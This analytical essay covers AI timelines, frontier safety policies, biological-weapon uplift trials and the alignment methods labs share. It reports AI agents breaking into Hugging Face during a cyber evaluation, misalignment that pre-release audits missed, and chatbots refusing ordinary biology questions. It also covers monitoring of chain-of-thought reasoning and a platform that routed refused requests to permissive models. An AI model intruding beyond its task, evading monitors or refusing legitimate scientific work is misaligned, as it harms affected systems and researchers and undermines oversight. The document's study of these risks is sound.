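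Both sets of results could be right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, works best on such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports AI completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. If ease of checking is the main difference between the two sets of results, it is more useful to forecasters than task length. Forecasters would then need to know how much of AI research is easy to check. A lab might halve the time it spends running experiments, for example, but still take as long to choose which ones to run.

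OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time, measured before further training. This measure does not depend on METR's tasks or Anthropic's staff, but someone would still have to show how it relates to the ability to do research.

### What a wrong date would cost

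If short timelines are wrong, acting on them does the most harm to slow work. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 will finish around 2031, and a funder who expects superhuman researchers in 2027 has little reason to pay for the degree. The same applies to basic research without quick results and to building a competent regulator. Anthropic writes that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build and concludes, "We don't have that long." If Anthropic is mistaken about the date, there were decades available to build such systems for AI, and the work should have started.

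A government that wrongly expects AGI around 2050 may see no hurry to secure models against theft, place auditors in laboratories or agree with rivals on how to stop a dangerous training run. Lifland and colleagues think that no company is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the recipe for one. Preparing too early wastes money and some specialists' time, but a country that prepares too late may be unable to correct the mistake if such AI is as dangerous as these forecasters fear.

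Planning for an early arrival can therefore make sense even for people who doubt it will happen. An analysis from Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true, but its author still thought society was badly underprepared for such systems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives within two years, and a funder must choose between an emergency plan that helps only in that case and a training programme that helps only if AI arrives later. The plan is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good in an early arrival as the programme would do in a later one. If the chance were 6%, the plan would have to do nearly 16 times as much good.

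This argument supports some spending on early arrival, but it doesn't make the early date any more likely. The case for each further grant is also weaker. If every large funder makes the same calculation and pays for emergency plans, the tenth plan adds little, and nobody has trained the people who will be needed in 2035. Thezvi similarly argues that a plan should work whether or not AI arrives in 2027. Protecting models from theft is useful in both cases. Doctoral training won't help if AI arrives in 2027, so it depends on some funders being willing to bet on the later date.

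## The dangerous capabilities that labs and governments test for

A developer that expects dangerous AI has to decide which dangers to look for. Most of the leading developers publish their choice in a *frontier safety policy*, which explains how they will test their strongest models and what they will do when those models become dangerous. The developer names a danger, such as someone making a biological weapon, and works out how a model could contribute to it. It then sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, and tests new models against it.

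OpenAI, for example, sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. It promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards are in place. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

These policies direct much of the testing of advanced AI. If they all cover the same dangers, a danger missing from one is probably missing from the rest.

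### What twelve policies cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and lists the dangers each policy covers. The totals below come from counting those entries.

| Danger | Policies that name it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10, or 11 with Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
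| Loss of human control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

Cohere's policy is the only one that does not list biological or chemical weapons. Cohere sells AI models to businesses, and its list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code and illegal discrimination.

The totals make the policies look more alike than they are. Only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy counts towards the total for cyberattacks, but at the time the company was still investigating the danger and had not set a threshold for it. The total of six for automated AI research leaves out Meta's policy because it treats such research as something that could make other dangers worse.

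Even developers that set a threshold for the same danger define it differently. Three of them describe help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons as follows.

| Developer | What the model would do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Give "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
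| Amazon | Enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | Other publicly available research and tools |

The comparison in the last column can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose another company's free model already gives novices most of the help they need. A new OpenAI model that gives the same help could reach the threshold, because nobody had such a tool in 2021. But Amazon could argue that its own model adds nothing to what is publicly available.

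xAI measures something else. It requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is a test of refusals, so a model that knows how to make a weapon passes if it usually declines to explain.

Several policies have changed since METR compared them in December 2025. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the threshold described above and added a lower one for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

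OpenAI's main policy is still its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 9 November, the recent posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page did not include a replacement.

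### Where the categories came from

The list is older than any of these policies. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* argued that developers must be able to test their models for dangerous capabilities. It had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and policy institutes, and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Staff of three rival labs and a future evaluator therefore already agreed on the basic approach.

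Governments and companies then produced a series of similar lists.

| Date | Document | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; self-replication; bias and discrimination |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order, in its definition of the riskiest models | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control |
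| November 2023 | Declaration of the Bletchley summit | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Biosecurity; cybersecurity; autonomy; machine-learning research |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
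| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; evasion of control |

Biology, cyberattacks and some form of AI escaping human control appear in every row. Manipulation appears in only some, although manipulation and cyberattacks were the two examples of dangerous capabilities in the 2023 paper's abstract.

METR proposed the policy format in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) made the first comparison that August, when there were three policies. By December 2025, twenty companies had made the promise and twelve had published a policy, nine of them after the first three were available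 to read.

The EU and California then wrote similar categories into rules. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to assess all four dangers it lists and set measurable risk levels for each. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

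The EU Code covers models that make a cyberattack easier for a human criminal, but SB 53's clause covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who closely directs a model would seem to fall outside SB 53's clause.

Safety institutes test for many of the same dangers. UK AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete. According to METR, a US national security memorandum required CAISI's predecessor to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities.

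Chinese companies have published less. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from December 2025, lists 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had made the Seoul promise but had not yet published a framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published one in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. Its tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, automated AI research and persuasion.

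### Copying, law or separate judgement

Several developers acknowledge borrowing from earlier work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first policy, pointed readers to METR's 2023 proposal and to the company's commitments to the White House. Google DeepMind's current framework has a footnote listing work that informed it, including documents from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

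METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any developer may copy, has example wording for most of the EU Code's four dangers, though METR does not present it as an ideal policy. Its cyber threshold is an AI that can solve half of the hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This is a time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so a developer who adopted the wording would also adopt any weakness in that measure.

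The template's threshold for biological and chemical weapons relies on other companies' decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached such a threshold. Under METR's wording, a model with similar test scores counts as having reached the template's threshold too, unless later evidence shows otherwise. A new company that kept this wording would be adopting the three companies' judgement.

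METR proposed the format for AI developers' safety policies, compared the resulting policies and wrote a template. It also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Publishing all this work makes it easier for outsiders to find mistakes. But if METR overlooked a danger, that danger could be missing from both a new developer's policy and the outside review of an established developer.

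The law's influence is easiest to see at OpenAI, which has one policy for its own purposes and another for regulators. The first tracks three dangers, and manipulation appears only in the second. The regulatory policy also defines CBRN and cyber risks almost word for word as the EU Code does, and it uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. This is good evidence that OpenAI included manipulation because a rule requires it.

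The original list can't have come from legal requirements, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before either set of rules existed. The labs also kept the main dangers on their lists when one government lost interest. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework still tracked biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The labs also show signs of separate judgement, mostly where their policies differ. Meta's policy covers automated fraud, including scams in which the fraudster spends weeks gaining the victim's trust. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Because these criteria are published, outsiders can check whether OpenAI applied them consistently.

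A developer could give strong evidence that it chose its own list of dangers by publishing the ones it considered and rejected, with its reasons. A company that copied its list would have few rejected candidates to show. Testing for more than any rule requires also suggests independent judgment, as does continuing to test after a requirement lapses.

On the present evidence, the format of the policies spread by copying, as did some of the wording. The choice of main dangers probably came from discussions in 2023 among people who worked together or read one another's work. The eleven policies that name biological or chemical weapons therefore reflect far fewer than eleven independent judgements, and evidence for that danger has to come from experiments on how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

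### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main safety policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead handle the danger through measures such as its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite, announcing more risk domains in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new version of the framework set a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this (*Google AI risk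 document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google DeepMind (2026) described a method for testing manipulation in March. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI with less explicit instructions, or no AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe participants' behavior. The company assesses both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. It still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory.

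OpenAI mainly argues that tests before release are the wrong way to guard against influence campaigns. A campaign to influence an election may need hundreds of fake accounts and a way to reach voters, which a company can spot by watching how people use its product but would miss in a laboratory test of one conversation. OpenAI investigates such campaigns, and in October 2026 it published a report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI.

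But monitoring begins after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. It also doesn't work for models that people can download and run on their own computers. A threshold would make a developer consider both problems in advance.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study involving UK AISI and other institutions, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts could choose their topics, research them and practise for hours, and there were cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive.

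In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Much of its advantage seems to come from writing faster and sending longer messages. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

These results count against leaving persuasion out on the grounds that it can't be measured. They are less informative about how much harm it could do. Participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a propagandist must first get people's attention. Persuading someone to give to charity is also very different from deceiving them, and accurate information can be persuasive. A hostile government might achieve much less with the same ability, or it might change an election by succeeding several times as often as a canvasser across millions of conversations.

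The EU Code has since led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documents again. OpenAI's regulatory framework sets three risk levels each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, a danger the company says it is at an early stage in assessing. The published document is a summary, so a fuller version may contain more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both list manipulation as a category, but only Google DeepMind has publicly defined an unacceptable level of it, so comparing their categories alone would overstate how much they agree.

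Their disagreement is useful. Two well-informed companies made opposite choices from much the same evidence, which would have been unlikely if they had copied from one source. If manipulation turns out to be a serious danger, at least one leading lab will have a threshold and some experience of testing for it, while the other will have saved the effort if it doesn't.

### Dangers outside the common list

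The criteria for choosing dangers exclude some kinds of harm, however large. OpenAI's list excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure. Its last criterion also requires a danger to be immediate or irreversible, and SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident. If AI companions made a million people slightly more isolated each year, the total harm could be large without any single event that either definition would cover.

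METR's template asks developers to review a wider range of risks, including threats to freedom of expression, economic security and the concentration of power. Developers who use it must analyse the EU Code's four dangers but can decide which of the others to analyse.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies also neglect dangers that cross categories. He gives four examples:

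- a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in a biological laboratory;
- large numbers of AI agents that commit crimes or assist in them;
- a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is;
- serious psychological harm to vulnerable people from long use of a chatbot.

Mengesha credits the leading labs with clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards. But he objects that each trigger covers one type of danger at one company, and that the policies focus much more on preventing a disaster than on responding to one. If a model escaped, the labs, cloud providers and governments might only then start discussing what to do. He blames incentives, because a company that prepares for emergencies pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit.

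Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each lab, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act and what it would do. Comparing the plans could then reveal gaps and conflicts. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies might file vague plans to keep their options open. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts and making companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act.

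An incident in July 2026 fits his argument. OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI tracked cyber ability, but it had put the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction among its "research categories", the dangers it wanted to study further before setting thresholds. Policies that sort dangers into separate categories can miss an event that belongs in two of them, although a better category alone would not have kept the agents contained.

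Developers can reply that a frontier safety policy was never meant to cover every risk. Google DeepMind says its framework adds to company practices that deal with other risks, and discrimination and fraud are already illegal in many countries. This reply is fair for familiar harms but weaker for new ones, such as dependence on chatbots, for which there may be no law or dedicated team.

### The case for common categories

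Common categories let outsiders compare companies. When OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" ability in its Astra model, outsiders could look up what that meant. Under one definition, a model has critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a warning would be much harder to interpret if every company defined its own categories of danger.

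They also let evaluators share the cost of good tests. A realistic biological or cyber test requires specialists that few organisations can hire, but an institute that has one good test can use it on every lab's models. The results show which lab's model is more dangerous, as long as the test measures the right thing.

The law also needs common categories. A regulator can fine a company for ignoring a danger that a rule defines, but would struggle to enforce a duty to consider whatever seems important. Some safeguards also work only if everyone adopts them. If one lab secures a dangerous model but thieves steal an equally capable one from a rival, the first lab's security achieves little. Google DeepMind says some of its safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

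For the same reason, Google DeepMind's policy allows it to consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. Mengesha found that Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Each exception makes sense for the company that uses it, but together they allow one careless developer to lower the standard at several others. A legal minimum could prevent this.

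By December 2026 OpenAI was also asking for common thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they build AI that passes agreed limits on how far it may exceed human abilities. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors. It left open where the first limit should be and how a lab would show that its safeguards were adequate.

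Labs and institutes can all test for the EU Code's four dangers and report the results in the same way, as a common minimum, while each also investigates at least one danger that the others haven't. A fifth lab with a limited budget would probably teach the world more by running the first serious test of long-term dependence on chatbots than by running another version of a biology test that four others already run.

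## The assumption that AI helps novices make biological weapons

Biological attacks are very rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that the people who want to commit one seldom have the skill. Many AI developers and officials fear that a chatbot could supply that skill. Nearly all the safety policies that METR compared name biological or chemical weapons, and some set a threshold for helping novices. Labs, governments and evaluators planned around this danger for about two years before anyone ran a large laboratory test of it.

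The basic test is to give one group of beginners an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. The difference is called *uplift*.

### Two studies of planning in 2024

The first studies involved no laboratory work. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the American research institute RAND asked small teams to play the attackers and write a plan. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

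Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's conclusion might be overstated, because the study tested only whether people could produce a plan. The study also had only 15 teams of three, divided among four scenarios, so one gifted team could have changed the outcome. The two studies are some evidence that the chatbots of the time did not turn beginners into expert planners. They could easily have missed a small benefit, and they could not show whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory or how much later models would help.

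Later that year, government scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began to test how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

### Why the labs acted in 2025

SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. According to an essay for METR (2026) by a researcher from the later trial, labs had previously used scores below expert level to help rule out danger. They could no longer do so once models beat the experts.

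In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, and in July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological danger. Google also added precautions. The companies said they could not rule out that their models would help a novice, which is a much weaker claim than that the models would help.

A company can truthfully say it cannot rule out a danger even if the danger does not exist. The three decisions therefore add little evidence of uplift beyond the test scores that influenced them, and those scores measure what a model knows. In a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, biology novices with AI help scored 28% on SecureBio's test. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Part of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but it also suggests that novices fail to obtain much of what a model knows.

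### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

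The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so the filters cannot have caused the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

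The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

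The researchers and the forecasters both overestimated how many beginners would finish, and both wrongly expected AI to more than double that number.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' trust in their chatbots fell during the study.

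Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had succeeded. Such post hoc analyses deserve less weight than planned ones, because a researcher can try several and report the most interesting.

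### Why the trial did not settle the question

In the main result, which covers the core tasks, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The data still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

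The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Its results may also understate how much AI can help a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

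A sceptic can accept that AI gives a small uplift on each task and still doubt the danger. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if seven steps each have a 50% chance of working, all seven will work less than 1% of the time. She thinks AI helps substantially with only one of the difficult steps. If AI made one step 1.4 times as likely to work, the chance of all seven working would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it did the same for every step, the chance would rise to about 8%. The overall uplift therefore depends on how many steps AI improves, as well as how much it improves each one. In the trial's statistical model, the uplift for the three core tasks together was only about 1.3, which is little sign of compounding.

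### Judgements about newer models

All of these results come from models that are now old, and four new ones came out while the trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what went wrong. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those with a workable approach was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had seemed to show a lack of manual skill.

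Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They reasonably expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody in their study followed the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

Labs publish their own judgements in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither statement is about novices. Anthropic has since revised its definition of that threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so comparing its verdicts requires checking which definition each one used.

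Outside experts have confirmed that chatbots will give advice on making biological weapons, but not that a beginner could use it. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report in which biosecurity experts described detailed and alarming answers from several chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. No novice trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the labs' ratings of those models still lack an independent laboratory test.

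### The people and tests that the field shares

Few people have the expertise to study this danger, and the same organisations appear in most of the evidence.

| Organisation | Its part in the evidence |
|---|---|
| SecureBio | Wrote the virology test; worked on the Scale AI study; helped with the 2025 trial; co-wrote the reanalysis |
| RAND | Ran one of the 2024 studies; helped with the trial; co-wrote the reanalysis |
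| Scale AI | Ran the study of novices taking the virology test; helped with the trial's operations |
| METR | Employs one of the trial's senior authors; wrote a template for labs' biological thresholds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Part-funded the trial and had a representative on its advisory board |

Some of the overlap involves individuals. Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, helped with the trial. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, first author of the paper that introduced the virology test, was one of three committee members who decided which participants had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for help with design and operations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lead author of the Scale AI study moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

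If SecureBio's test exaggerates how useful a model is in a laboratory, several labs will have made the same mistake, and some of the people best placed to notice it helped write the test. But these connections did not decide the trial's outcome. Its planners expected a large uplift, registered their main analysis in advance and published a result that contradicted their expectation. By Goldman's standard, that result deserves far more weight than another expert's agreement that the danger is real.

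### False alarms and missed dangers

Safeguards that wrongly block biology questions hurt mainly scientists. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a researcher described how Claude had refused to answer questions about the structure of DNA. When he and a colleague asked about preparing clinical samples, Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while all four of the freely downloadable models they tested answered. A month earlier, Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), so many of the earlier blocks had presumably protected nobody.

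Missing a real danger could do far more harm than guarding against a false one, but whether filters are worth having also depends on how likely the danger is and what research they obstruct. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI gives novices real help, and that if it does, filters cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.10% to 0.05%. The filters would then save an average of 0.2 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000, or 100 lives a year. They would be worth having if the medical research they obstruct would have saved fewer than 100 lives a year. Nobody knows the real numbers to within a factor of ten.

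Refusals also do less good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but they hinder researchers just as much. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes a platform that sent requests rejected by Claude to more permissive models. Filters can also be off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters were off for these chats for 11 months.

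Even so, the labs were right to act in 2025 without proof. The possible harm was enormous and irreversible, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can loosen a filter that proves too strict. Filters also take months to develop, according to METR's essay, so a lab that waited for a trial to show the danger would have no filter ready. The argument for caution is even stronger for a model that people can download, because its developer cannot take it back.

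It is harder to justify keeping the same rules indefinitely on the grounds that nobody can rule the danger out, since no affordable trial could rule it out completely. Analysts before the Iraq war treated every failed search for weapons as a sign of good concealment, and a lab could similarly dismiss every reassuring trial by saying that the next model will be better. The next model usually is better, so the objection has some force, but it also makes regular testing more important. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and METR's essay proposes running one about every six months. Labs could announce beforehand which results would make them tighten or relax their rules.

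Concentrating on novices may also draw attention away from more capable users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the five suspected cases of biological misuse Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. Anthropic could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medicine, and in one case it estimated that Claude had provided only limited uplift. A filter designed to stop beginners may do little against an expert with a plausible reason for asking. The new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* in November 2026, control materials, so they can help against both novices and experts, whichever AI model they used.

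## The alignment methods that the leading labs share

Filters on biology questions are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers also have to prevent harm that no user asked for, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers while doing an assigned task. Researchers use *alignment* to mean getting an AI system to do what people intend, including in situations its developers did not foresee.

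OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are competitors, but much of their alignment work uses the same five methods. Each method depends on a premise that nobody has proved.

| Method | What the lab does | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards a written specification | People or AI graders score a model's behaviour against a document, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common | Good behaviour in the situations covered will carry over to new ones |
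| Capability testing | Staff and outsiders measure what the model can do | The tests bring out the model's full abilities |
| Reading the chain of thought | Monitors, usually other AI models, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers | The written reasoning reflects the computation that matters |
| Interpretability | Researchers study the model's internal workings | The patterns they can find are the ones that cause dangerous behaviour |
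| Automated alignment research | AI systems propose and test ways to align other AI systems | People can recognise good safety research, and lessons from today's models apply to stronger ones |

### Where the plans differ

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own the Constitution. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes two main kinds of alignment training. In one, graders reward actions that fit the specification. He writes that this works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they obeyed a limit on manipulating people but broke other limits.

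The other kind relies on the text a model first learns from. Developers can write examples that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters already in that text. Pachocki warns that intensive training on difficult goals can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its principles to fit the goal. OpenAI uses both kinds.

Anthropic also uses its Constitution to judge finished models. In October 2026 it reported that its automated alignment assessment treats agreement with the Constitution as a core measure. This makes the results easy to interpret, but if the Constitution leaves out an important kind of bad behaviour, both the training and the assessment could miss it. Anthropic also reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. Evidence from interpretability could reveal a problem that the Constitution's writers had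 not considered.

The plans are most alike on capability testing. METR's first comparison of safety policies found that all three labs it covered planned tests to bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training as well as before and after release. But a model can have an ability without using it, so labs also audit how their models behave. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that such an audit could detect a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly.

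After its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Researchers' success in catching a saboteur they had built themselves was apparently a poor guide to whether they would catch a fault nobody had planned. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that no model can solve within the rules. These should help against the same failure, but the next one may be different.

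Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has covered the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control. It also describes the point at which automated monitoring would no longer be enough to manage that risk. Less is public about alignment at Meta and xAI, though both publish safety policies. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions concerns misuse and shows little about what a model would do on its own initiative.

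### Reading the chain of thought

Of the five methods, OpenAI has relied most on the chain of thought to check whether its training works. Pachocki calls it the company's "primary bet" for this purpose. A model whose training rewards only its results has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. OpenAI did not show users the reasoning of its first model trained this way, largely to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

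The method also assumes that the model needs to write its reasoning down. Most people need paper to multiply two nine-digit numbers, which leaves working that others can read, but they can multiply three by four in their heads. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier work showed that the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. A monitor should therefore see the most on the hard tasks where a model could do the most damage.

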